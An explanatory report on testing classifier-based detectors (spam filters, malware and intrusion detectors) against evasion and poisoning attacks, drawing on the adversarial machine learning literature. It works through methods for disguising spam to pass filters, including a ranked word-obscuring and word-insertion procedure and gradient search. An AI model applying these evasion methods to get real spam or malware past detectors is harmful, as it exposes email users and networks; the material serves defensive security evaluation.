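# Indiscriminate integrity attacks on classifiers: testing detectors when every malicious sample is disguised

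## What is an integrity attack on a classifier?

An integrity attack on a classifier is an attempt to get malicious inputs labelled legitimate. The targets are classifiers that label inputs as malicious or legitimate, such as spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detection systems. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and therefore, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to be attacked.

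An integrity attack is indiscriminate when the attacker wants to get a broad class of malicious inputs past the classifier rather than a particular one. Researchers usually test classifiers against such attacks in the laboratory by disguising every malicious sample in a test set and counting how many the classifier still catches. The meaning of this count depends on how the classifier works and what the researchers assume about the attacker.

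### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector is a classifier that labels each input legitimate or malicious. Take a spam filter of the simplest kind. Its designer picks a list of words, perhaps several thousand, and the program turns each email into a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every listed word that occurs in it. These entries are the features. Training on emails that people have already sorted gives each word a weight, which is positive (roughly speaking) if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. For a new email the filter adds up the weights of the words present and gets a score:

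s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The filter marks an email as spam if its score reaches a fixed number, the threshold. Suppose "prize" weighs 2, "click" 1.5, "invoice" −1 and "meeting" −2, and the threshold is 1. An email with "click" and "prize" scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. If the sender adds "invoice" and "meeting", the score drops to 0.5 and the email reaches the inbox. Real filters are larger, but some are hardly more complicated. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) experiment on a filter of this design and note that SpamAssassin and several other working filters include one like it.

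A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate input labelled malicious, such as a job offer sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a malicious input labelled legitimate. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious samples that the detector labels malicious. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate samples that it labels malicious. A filter that blocks 950 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

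Lowering the threshold increases both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the filter stops more spam but also more legitimate mail. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left because it catches most malicious inputs before false alarms become common. A detection rate means very little without its false positive rate, since any detector can reach 100% detection by flagging everything.

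Designers mostly care about the left-hand end of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is low, partly because malicious inputs are often rare. If 100 of 100,000 apps are malicious, a false positive rate of 1% produces 999 false alarms, against at most 100 correct detections. In email, losing a legitimate message also does more harm than letting a piece of spam through. Biggio and colleagues therefore score their filters by the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0 and 10%.

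### Why ordinary testing leaves out the opponent

The standard way to estimate both rates is to hold back part of the collected data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part held back. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the detector's inputs in use will follow the same distribution as the collected data. An opponent deliberately breaks this assumption. For example, when a filter blocks a spammer's messages, the spammer rewrites them, so later mail differs from the test set.

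A classifier's accuracy can be much lower on disguised samples than on an ordinary test. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) recount a test on emails from the Enron collection, a standard research set. A deep-learning classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 40% when an algorithm called DeepWordBug made small character changes to the emails. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the 99% alone. The paper also cites a figure of 99.9% for the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks. That figure isn't comparable with the Enron results, because they come from a different filter and accuracy also counts mistakes on legitimate mail.

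Ordinary testing can also fail to show which of several detectors is safest. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. The filters performed almost alike on unaltered mail but broke down at different points under simulated attack.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models an attack on a classifier as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which produces the classifier f = H(X) from a training set X drawn from a distribution P_T. The attacker chooses a procedure A, which produces the distribution of test inputs, P_E = A(X, f). Each side's score depends on how f performs on those inputs. Cross-validation amounts to setting P_E equal to P_T. In the game, P_E can depend on f, so the attacker can concentrate test inputs where the classifier is weak. How much A may use X and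 f varies with the setting; in the least restrictive case, the attacker knows both completely.

Data also change without an attacker, as when the topics of legitimate email drift over the years. In that case, it makes sense to measure how fast a classifier recovers after the change. Biggio and colleagues instead want a security test to find the most damaging attacks before the detector goes into service. Otherwise, an arms race follows in which attackers find a hole, designers collect the new samples and retrain, and attackers look again. Biggio and colleagues propose that designers play the attacker's role first, in a what-if analysis. This analysis estimates how much performance the detector would lose under a given attack, but doesn't forecast which attacks will come.

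### Kinds of attack

A what-if analysis requires a list of possible attacks. The field's most widely used list goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which sorts attacks along three axes: the attacker's influence over the classifier, the security violation that results, and the specificity of the attacker's aim. The 2010 paper added the game and a set of worked spam examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) then added a third kind of violation.

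**Influence** concerns which data the attacker can touch. In a causative attack, now more often called poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Ahead of the campaign the spammer mails out a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same nine words, so a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If it retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the sales pitch gets through later. (If it doesn't retrain in time, the trick fails.)

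In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and targets the trained classifier, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. An exploratory attack that alters inputs to get them past the classifier is now called an evasion attack. The current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes poisoning as in one sense the more fundamental attack on learning, because modified inputs can fool many kinds of system but poisoning works only on systems that learn.

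**Security violation** refers to the kind of failure an attack causes. An integrity attack causes false negatives, such as the watch advertisement landing in the inbox. An availability attack causes enough errors to make the detector unusable. Barreno demonstrated one against SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, the filter trains on them as spam, and it then starts marking legitimate mail as spam too. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Huang and colleagues suggest that a spammer might do this because a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements.

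Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the detector's responses to learn confidential information about its training data. For example, a sender might submit test messages to a filter trained on one company's mail and infer from the verdicts which project names appear in that mail.

All three papers define integrity attacks as those that cause false negatives, but their definitions of availability attacks differ slightly. The 2006 and 2011 papers define availability attacks as those that cause many false positives and false negatives, while the 2010 paper describes them as denial of service, usually through false positives.

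Integrity and evasion are separate properties of an attack, and either can occur without the other. The watch seller's advance mailing is an integrity attack that works by poisoning. An availability attack can also work without interfering with training. In one of Barreno and colleagues' examples, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. They thought such attacks on the learning component would be uncommon, since an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to shut a service down. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) left the category out because it was of no current interest. That judgement now looks dated, as the NIST taxonomy has an entry for energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a neural network's service and require only the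 ability to send it queries.

**Specificity**, the remaining axis, runs from targeted to indiscriminate, with a continuum between.

From here on, this report covers integrity attacks made at test time, in which the attacker alters malicious inputs to a trained classifier but never touches its training data. Researchers had a practical reason to start with these attacks. Huang and colleagues observed that the attacks real spammers were known to use against working filters tended to be of this kind. The spammers either obscured the parts of a message that looked most like spam or added content that didn't look like spam.

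An integrity attack changes the scores of malicious inputs but not those of legitimate ones. If the threshold stays fixed, the detection rate falls while the false positive rate stays the same, so the classifier's operating point moves straight down on a ROC plot. The defender can recover some of the lost detections by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

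A filter's detection rate under attack depends on who is attacking, so a figure such as 60% isn't meaningful until the attacker is specified. Biggio and colleagues ask testers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in any simulated attack. If the attacker acts rationally, these determine the best strategy, which the test can then imitate.

The attacker's goal is to maximise or minimise some quantity. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, this may be the share of malicious samples labelled legitimate, which is one minus the detection rate. In a targeted privacy attack, the attacker might instead try to minimise the number of queries needed to recover a particular user's fingerprint data.

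Knowledge breaks down into parts, any of which the attacker may have or lack:

- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the type of classifier it produces
- the trained parameters, such as the weights and threshold of the spam filter above
- feedback, for example the labels that the detector returns on messages the attacker sends it

An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the trained classifier, including its parameters. In the NIST taxonomy, an attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if it falls in between. *Wild Patterns* (2017) argues that even attackers who supposedly need no substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or training data, only the ability to query the system, effectively know something about the training data.

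A tester must decide how much the attacker knows about the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Barreno and colleagues follow the usual practice in computer security of overestimating the attacker when in doubt. This is sensible because a filter may do well in a test only because the attacker knows little about it, and it loses that protection if its weights leak or somebody works them out by sending test messages. The drawback is that the attacker in the test may know much more than any the filter will meet in practice.

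Capability covers what the attacker can change. It includes the influence axis again, which is whether the attacker can change training data, test inputs or both. It also includes how many samples of each class the attacker controls, whether the attack shifts the proportions of the two classes, and which features the attacker can alter and how far. Changes to features are also limited by what the sample is for, since disguised malware must still run and disguised spam must still be readable enough to sell something.

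In Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment, the attacker wants as much spam as possible to pass and knows all the classifier's weights and its threshold. The attacker can insert or obscure up to a fixed number of words in every spam message but cannot alter legitimate messages. Changing any of these assumptions can change the measured detection rate. For instance, an attacker who had to guess the weights would use some of the allowed changes on words that barely affect the score.

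## What separates an indiscriminate attack from a targeted one?

A forger who writes a fake invoice for one company's accountant is a targeted attacker, and a bulk mailer selling pills is an indiscriminate one. Researchers mostly agree on cases like these, but they differ on how much the indiscriminate attacker wants to get past the detector, and some use "targeted" to mean something else.

### One success or as many as possible

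Huang and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that focuses on "a single or small set of target points", and an indiscriminate attack as one with a more flexible goal, such as "any false negative". *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which studies attacks on the Android malware detector Drebin, likewise calls an attack indiscriminate if, for the attacker, "any misclassified sample meets her goal". Under both definitions of an indiscriminate attack, taken literally, the attacker can stop after one success.

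Biggio and colleagues suggest that an indiscriminate integrity attack could have a more demanding goal, to "maximize the fraction of misclassified malicious samples". A spammer with this goal wants as many messages as possible to get through, so delivering only one in a million would be a failure.

The goals are easy to write down. Suppose the attacker has N malicious samples and alters each of them within some limit. Let mᵢ be 1 if the detector labels the altered sample i legitimate and 0 if it catches it. Then the attacker maximises one of the following:

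- **Targeted at sample t:** P(mₜ = 1)
- **Indiscriminate, any success:** P(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≥ 1)
- **Indiscriminate, largest share:** E[(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N]

Here P is a probability and E an average over whatever is uncertain, such as the attacker's guesses about the detector.

The goal often makes no difference to how the attacker disguises a given sample. Demontis and colleagues use one formula for targeted and indiscriminate evasion: among all the permitted versions of a sample, choose the one with the lowest estimated score. They can treat each sample separately because altering one doesn't restrict what the attacker can do to another. (This would change if the attacker had, say, a fixed number of hours to spend on the whole campaign.)

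The attacker's goal changes what counts as success. Suppose a spammer has five messages, which need changes to at least 2, 5, 9, 12 and 30 words to get past a filter. These numbers are the messages' evasion distances. If the spammer can change up to five words per message, two messages get through. A spammer who needs any one message to arrive has succeeded completely, while one who wants as many as possible to arrive has succeeded with 40% of them. A spammer who specifically needs the fifth message delivered fails unless the limit is at least 30 words.

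The definitions also leave open whether the target is a sample or a victim. Demontis and colleagues' example, a specific piece of malware meant for a particular device, fixes both. But the forger might send the accountant twenty different fake invoices and need only one to arrive. Only the victim is fixed in that case, so this targeted attack has the any-success goal with N = 20.

Some attacks fall in between, such as those aimed at one bank's customers or one model of phone. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes an intermediate attack on training data, subpopulation poisoning, which affects every sample in a group that shares certain features. They list it under targeted poisoning, although the group could be large.

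### Five hundred attempts

The two indiscriminate goals can give very different verdicts on the same detector. Take a detector with a detection rate of 99% and an attacker who makes 500 attempts, each of which passes or fails independently of the others. On average 1% of the attempts pass, which is five. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The detector stops nearly all of the attacks but will almost certainly let at least one through. After only 69 attempts, the attacker has about an even chance of having succeeded at least once. A targeted attacker who gets a single attempt has a 1% chance.

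Improving the detector also affects the two goals differently. Suppose its designers reduce the miss rate tenfold, to 0.1%. The average share that passes also falls tenfold, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts falls only to about 39%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a detection rate of about 99.998%.

This calculation relies heavily on the attempts being independent. If the attacker sends 500 copies of one message to a filter that always treats identical messages the same way, either all of them pass or none do. The average share that passes is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is now also 1%. Real campaigns presumably fall between these extremes, since spammers and malware writers reuse material but vary it. To estimate how likely an intruder is to get in, a company therefore needs to know the detection rate, how many attempts to expect, and how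 similar they will be.

The realistic goal depends on how the attacker profits. A pill seller earns more when more messages are delivered, so the largest share is the natural goal. An intruder who wants a foothold in a company's network may need only one infected laptop. Demontis and colleagues illustrate their any-success definition with an attacker who wants to launch an indiscriminate campaign, but most people who launch a campaign would want more than one success. The usual laboratory test measures the detection rate, so it tests the largest-share goal whatever definition the paper gives.

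### Specificity is not coverage

An attack's coverage, α, is the share of malicious samples that the attacker alters. Coverage can vary independently of the attacker's goal, so an indiscriminate attacker need not alter every malicious sample, nor must a targeted attacker alter only one or a few. Biggio and colleagues show this in three experiments that simulate integrity attacks.

| Detector | Goal | What the attacker does | Coverage α of the test set |
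|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Indiscriminate | Inserts or obscures words in spam | 1 |
| Fingerprint and face check | Targeted | Fakes one trait of a chosen user | 1 |
| Network intrusion detector | Indiscriminate | Plants samples in the training data | 0 |

The spam experiment fits the expected pattern, with an indiscriminate goal and full coverage.

In the biometric experiment, a system compares a person's fingerprint and face with the stored records of the user they claim to be. The malicious samples are attempts by impostors. The attack is targeted because each impostor picks a particular user and presents a fake of that user's fingerprint or face. Biggio and colleagues simulated the fakes by replacing the impostor's matching score for the faked trait with a genuine user's score, as if the copy were perfect. They did this for every impostor in the test set, so α = 1.

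The result is an average over many targeted attacks, each with its own victim. More generally, the share of altered samples that pass equals the chance that a targeted attack on a randomly chosen sample succeeds. It may be a poor guide to any particular target. In the example of the five spam messages, a limit of five words gives an average success rate of 40%, but the chance for each message is either 0 or 100%.

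The intrusion experiment has the opposite combination. The detector learns what normal network traffic looks like from packets collected while in service, and raises an alarm when a packet looks unusual. The attacker wants as many intrusions as possible to pass, the same goal as the spammer's. During the collection period, the attacker sends harmless packets with the same mix of byte values as the planned intrusions. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusion would produce such a packet. The detector learns to accept this mix, so the attacker can later send the real intrusions as unaltered test samples, which means α = 0.

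Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on two versions of the detector, which differed in a parameter that controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. The closer-fitting version was slightly better without an attack, but became the worse one once the planted packets made up about 1% of the training data. The other version's performance hardly changed until the planted packets exceeded 30%.

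Because specificity describes the attacker's goal and coverage describes what the attacker does to the test samples, a paper that calls its attack indiscriminate still has to state α.

### What "targeted" means in image recognition

Research on image recognition uses "targeted" in another sense. There, a targeted attack makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack makes it choose any wrong label. Either kind of attack may involve only one image.

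*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) extended poisoning attacks from two classes to many and introduced separate names for the two distinctions. Attack specificity concerns which samples the attacker wants misclassified, and runs from targeted to indiscriminate as before. Error specificity concerns which wrong label the attacker wants. An error-specific attack aims for a chosen label, and an error-generic attack accepts any label except the true one. The survey *Wild Patterns* uses the same scheme. Both papers note that some earlier work used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the kind of error, and both avoid that usage because readers could confuse it with the older meaning.

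The two distinctions can combine in any way. Making one particular stop sign unrecognisable is a targeted, error-generic attack. Getting a car to read every stop sign in a city as a speed limit sign is indiscriminate and error-specific.

*Wild Patterns* also gives formulas for evasion. Let f_c(x′) be the classifier's confidence that the altered sample x′ belongs to class c. The attacker maximises one of these:

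- **Error-generic:** the highest f_c(x′) among the wrong classes, minus the confidence in the true class
- **Error-specific:** the confidence in the chosen class, minus the highest f_c(x′) among all the other classes

The survey's example is a robot that recognises 28 kinds of object. If someone alters a picture of a laundry detergent bottle, the robot could give it any of 27 wrong labels. An error-generic attacker pushes the picture towards the closest wrong label. An error-specific attacker who wants the robot to label it a cup may have to change the picture more, because another wrong label could be closer.

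With only two classes, the formulas are identical for malicious samples because the only wrong label is "legitimate". Both attackers therefore maximise f_legitimate(x′) − f_malicious(x′). For a spam filter with a single score, this means making the score as low as possible. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore call error-specific attacks plausible only in problems with more than two classes. The two attacks would differ again if the detector also named the type of intrusion, since an attacker might then want to pass off a serious break-in as a harmless scan.

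An attacker on a two-class detector can still choose between causing false negatives and false positives, but this is a choice about which samples to attack. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. That attack is targeted because it concerns one app, and it causes a false positive. Huang and colleagues tested a similar attack on SpamBayes. The attacker guesses some of the words in a particular legitimate email and puts them in spam that the filter will train on, so that the filter later blocks that email.

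The separate names haven't ended the confusion. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy partly to standardise terms, but their 2025 edition uses "targeted" in both senses. In its passage on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts. In its glossary, a targeted poisoning attack changes the prediction on a few samples. The taxonomy and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, both use "indiscriminate" for poisoning that degrades a model on all samples, which they treat as an availability attack. The NIST index lists evasion among the integrity violations but has no separate entry for indiscriminate evasion.

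Other recent papers are equally divided:

- *Divided We Fall* (2025) defines targeted attacks by the inputs they concern, but treats "indiscriminate" as another word for "untargeted" and defines both as causing any misclassification.
- *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) keeps the older distinction between specific data points and wider degradation.
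- *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) uses the image-recognition sense, although its subject is intrusion detection.

Readers can usually tell which sense of "targeted" a paper is using by checking what the attacker picks in advance. In the older sense it is a sample or a victim, and in the image-recognition sense it is a wrong label.

### Different attackers call for different defences

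The distinction can affect how a defender should run a detector. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) consider a defender who has two classifiers and can pick one at random for each input. Random switching makes the defender harder to predict, but if one classifier is less accurate, some inputs go to the worse one. Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy against targeted attacks is to use each classifier half the time, while against indiscriminate attacks it is usually best to use the more accurate one every time.

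Call the less accurate classifier h₁ and the more accurate one h₂, with error rates ε₁ and ε₂. The defender uses h₁ with probability p, and the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs. A targeted attacker finds an input that fools one of them. If the defender happens to use that classifier, the attack succeeds. If the defender uses the other, Vorobeychik and Li assume that it still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker's chances are therefore:

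- **Attacking h₁:** p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ
- **Attacking h₂:** (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ

An attacker who knows p chooses the attack with the higher chance of success. Raising p increases the first chance and decreases the second, so the defender does best when they are equal, at p = 1/2. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, but would always succeed if the defender used only one classifier. The error rates don't affect this result because, under the model's assumptions, the attacker can always find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

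The benefit is small when both classifiers are good. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so Δ can't exceed ε₁ + ε₂. With error rates of 3% and 1%, Δ is at most 4% and the targeted attacker still succeeds at least 98% of the time. By this formula, a defender should choose the two classifiers that disagree most often, even if both are terrible. Vorobeychik and Li call that strategy clearly unreasonable and take it as a sign that modeling only targeted attacks leaves something out.

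Their indiscriminate attacker can't hand-pick an input and tampers with a broad class of them instead. In the simplest version, the tampering affects a share f of all inputs, and every affected input gets the wrong label whichever classifier the defender uses. The defender's total error is then

f + (1 − f)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂)

Switching can't reduce errors on the affected inputs, so the defender can only reduce errors on the rest, by always using h₂ (p = 0). If f is 20% and the error rates are again 3% and 1%, the total error is 20.8% with h₂ alone and 21.6% when using each classifier half the time.

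Using h₂ alone is not always best. The share f of inputs affected by tampering may depend on which classifier the attacker studies, and the attacker may study the one that the defender seems to use most. Suppose that tampering designed for h₂ affects 21% of inputs and tampering designed for h₁ affects 20%. Using h₂ alone gives a total error of about 21.8%. Switching evenly between the two classifiers gives 21.6%, because in the model the attacker settles on h₁ when both are equally common. Vorobeychik and Li expect the two shares to be about equal in practice, which would favour h₂ alone. But when the classifiers are almost equally accurate, a difference of one percentage point between the shares is enough to make even switching better, although the gain is tiny.

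A more serious limitation is the assumption that an alteration that evades one classifier also evades the other. This fits an attacker who changes a spam template without studying any particular filter. It fits less well in the spam test of Biggio and colleagues, where the spammer has an indiscriminate goal but uses one filter's weights to choose the best word changes for each message. Those changes might fail against a filter with different weights, in which case random switching could preserve some detections.

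A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), supports this. It measures the average error under attack when the attacker can alter any input within fixed limits. With two classifiers, the defender's best policy is again either to switch evenly between them or to use the same one every time. A large gap between their error rates under attack favours using one. When the gap is small, switching evenly can be better, even though the attacker may alter every input.

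## How is an attack on every malicious sample simulated?

To simulate an attack on every malicious sample, a tester has to disguise each one and build a new test set from the disguised samples. Building the test set is easy, but finding the best disguise for each sample can be easy or extremely hard, depending on the detector.

### Building the test set

Biggio and colleagues describe data under attack with three variables. Y is a sample's class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M). A is T (true) if the attacker altered the sample and F (false) otherwise. X is the sample's list of feature values. Each class is then a mixture of altered and unaltered samples:

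p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

For the malicious class, p(A=T|Y=M) is the coverage α. If spammers disguise 30% of their messages, 30% of the spam follows the distribution of disguised spam and the other 70% follows that of ordinary spam. Biggio and colleagues assume that unaltered samples keep the distribution of the collected data, so stationarity still holds for those samples.

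An attack on every malicious sample corresponds to these settings:

- p(A=T|Y=M) = 1 in the test data, which is meant to show the detector at its worst
- p(A=T|Y=L) = 0 in the test data, because the attacker doesn't control legitimate samples
- the same proportions of legitimate and malicious samples as in the collected data
- unaltered training data

One term of the mixture disappears from each class, so legitimate test samples follow their original distribution and malicious ones follow only the distribution of disguised samples.

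The distribution of disguised samples rarely has a formula, so the tester disguises the malicious samples at hand and uses the resulting collection in place of the distribution. Biggio and colleagues allow any technique for disguising samples, so the same procedure works for emails, fingerprints and network packets. For attacks that combine several kinds of alteration, such as faking both a fingerprint and a face, they suggest a separate variable A for each kind.

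The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the collected data into a training set and a test set, and train the detector on the training set.
2. Sort the test set into a pool of legitimate samples and a pool of malicious samples.
3. Alter every malicious sample to make a third pool.
4. Choose a class at random, using the probabilities p(Y).
5. Choose at random whether the sample is altered, using the probabilities p(A|Y) for that class.
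6. Pick a random sample from the matching pool, without removing it from the pool.
7. Add the sample to the new test set with its true class, and repeat from step 4 until the set is large enough.

The tester then measures the detector's performance on the new test set in the usual way.

At full coverage, step 5 isn't random, because every malicious sample is altered and no legitimate one is. The tester could skip the sampling and swap each malicious sample for its disguised version. This would be slightly more precise, since random picks repeat some samples and miss others. A random test set as large as the original leaves out about 37% of the original samples on average. The random steps are more useful when the attacker alters only some of the samples or changes the proportions of the classes.

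### The best disguise for a linear filter

Step 3 requires a method for disguising a sample. Take the spam filter that adds up word weights, and add a constant, called the bias, to its score so that the threshold can be zero. The filter then marks an email as spam if the score is 0 or more. The attacker knows the weights and can change up to k words in each message. A change either inserts a word or obscures one that is already there, for instance by writing "fr3e", which a person can read but the filter doesn't recognise. The attacker looks for the altered message x′ that solves this problem:

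minimise w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + … + wₙx′ₙ

subject to |x′₁ − x₁| + |x′₂ − x₂| + … + |x′ₙ − xₙ| ≤ k

Each term in the second line is 1 if the attacker changed that word and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changes. The attacker can't affect the bias, so it doesn't appear.

Biggio and colleagues point out that the problem of choosing which words to change has a simple exact solution. Trying every combination would be infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000. Obscuring a word with a positive weight lowers the score by that weight, and inserting a word with a negative weight lowers it by the weight's absolute value. No other change lowers the score. The attacker therefore sorts the useful changes for the message by absolute weight, largest first, and makes the first k.

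This is optimal because every change counts equally toward the limit and its effect on the score doesn't depend on the other changes. Suppose a set of changes includes one that lowers the score by 1 but leaves out one that lowers it by 2. Swapping them lowers the score by another point without using an extra change, so the original set wasn't the best. The same is true of any set that includes a smaller reduction but leaves out a larger one.

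The order of the list doesn't depend on k, so the tester can go down it one change at a time and note when the score first drops below zero. The number of changes made by then is the message's evasion distance, since no other set of the same size or smaller lowers the score further.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early paper that modelled spam filtering as a game, had posed the problem the other way round. Its attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets a message past the filter, called the minimum cost camouflage. If every change has the same cost and the threshold is fixed, both versions give the same number of misses, because a message can pass with k changes exactly when its evasion distance is at most k.

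The disguised messages depend on what the attacker minimises. An attacker who minimises the number of changes stops as soon as the message passes, while one who minimises the detector's score makes all k changes if each lowers it further. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, prefer to minimise the score, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and stop messages that only just pass.

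### Five spam messages

An example filter uses six words. Its weights are +2 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", +1 for "click", −1.5 for "meeting", −1 for "invoice" and −0.5 for "regards", and its bias is −0.5. The test set contains five spam messages.

| Message | Words present | Score | Best changes, in order | Evasion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free, winner, click | 4 | obscure "free", obscure "winner", insert "meeting" | 3 |
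| 2 | free, click | 2.5 | obscure "free", insert "meeting" | 2 |
| 3 | free | 1.5 | obscure "free" | 1 |
| 4 | winner, click | 2 | obscure "winner", insert "meeting" | 2 |
| 5 | click, meeting | −1 | none needed | 0 |

Message 1 has a score of 2 + 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 4. The attacker goes through the useful changes in order:

- Obscuring "free" lowers the score by 2, from 4 to 2.
- Obscuring "winner" lowers it by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5.
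- Inserting "meeting" lowers it by another 1.5, from 0.5 to −1, and the message passes.

"Winner" and "meeting" have the same absolute weight, so the attacker could make those two changes in either order. Two changes can lower the score by at most 3.5, to 0.5, so the evasion distance is 3.

Message 5 passes unchanged because "meeting" outweighs "click", so the filter would miss it in an ordinary test too. In a test with full coverage and a limit of one change, the attacker would still alter it, for instance by obscuring "click", which lowers the score to −2. This doesn't change the number of misses unless the defender also moves the threshold.

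### When some changes cost more than others

Counting changes assumes that they are all equally hard for the attacker to make. Dalvi and colleagues tried three measures of this difficulty on Ling-Spam, a collection of emails from a linguistics mailing list that includes 481 spam messages. Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that also adds up a weight for each word, and it missed 94 of the spam messages when none were disguised.

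| What the attacker could do to each message | Spam missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 |
| Add words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 |

Dalvi and colleagues' attacker doesn't alter messages that already pass or that would cost too much to disguise. The detector still misses as many messages as it would if the attacker altered every one within the same limits, because the first group would still pass and the second would still be caught.

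When every added word counts equally toward the attacker's limit, adding words in order of weight is again the best strategy. This is no longer true when longer words count for more. Suppose the attacker can add ten characters. One six-letter word lowers the score by 3, and two five-letter words lower it by 2 each. Choosing the largest reduction first means adding the six-letter word, which leaves no room for the others and lowers the score by only 3. Adding the two five-letter words would lower it by 4. Ranking the words by reduction per character also puts the six-letter word first, so it gives the same inferior result.

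Choosing the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem, in which you try to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues therefore rounded the scores to whole-number steps, which makes it practical to build the lowest-cost solution from those of smaller problems. Their attack took about half a second per email when costs depended on length, and less than five milliseconds when every word had the same cost.

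Counting changes also ignores whether a new word keeps the meaning of the old one. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" counts as two changes, one word removed and one inserted. Obscuring "free" and inserting "meeting" also counts as two, even though "meeting" has nothing to do with the sales pitch. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, therefore propose a cost function that accounts for synonym substitutions. They treat each malicious sample in the data as the message its sender would ideally send, so the cost measures how far a disguise departs from that message.

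Working out a separate disguise for each sample also takes effort. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) simulates an attacker who computes one set of changes, called a universal perturbation, and applies it to every malware sample. This is usually less effective than tailoring the changes to each sample. In the five-message example, messages 2 and 4 each need only two changes, but no single pair of changes gets both past the filter, because any pair that works for message 2 includes obscuring "free", which does nothing for message 4.

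### Non-linear detectors

A linear filter gives each word the same effect in every message, but in a neural network or other non-linear detector, the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the sample. For example, inserting "invoice" and "regards" together might help disguise a message even if inserting either word alone would not. An attacker who ranks changes one at a time could therefore miss the best pair. The tester usually has to replace the exact solution with a search that may fail.

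Biggio, Corona and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a version of each malicious sample with a lower detector score. The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest from a given point. Their algorithm starts at the original sample and takes a small step in the opposite direction. If the step goes further from the original than the limit allows, the algorithm moves back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling noticeably. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. For other detectors, it changes from point to point, and the search can end where every small step raises the score, even though a much lower score exists elsewhere.

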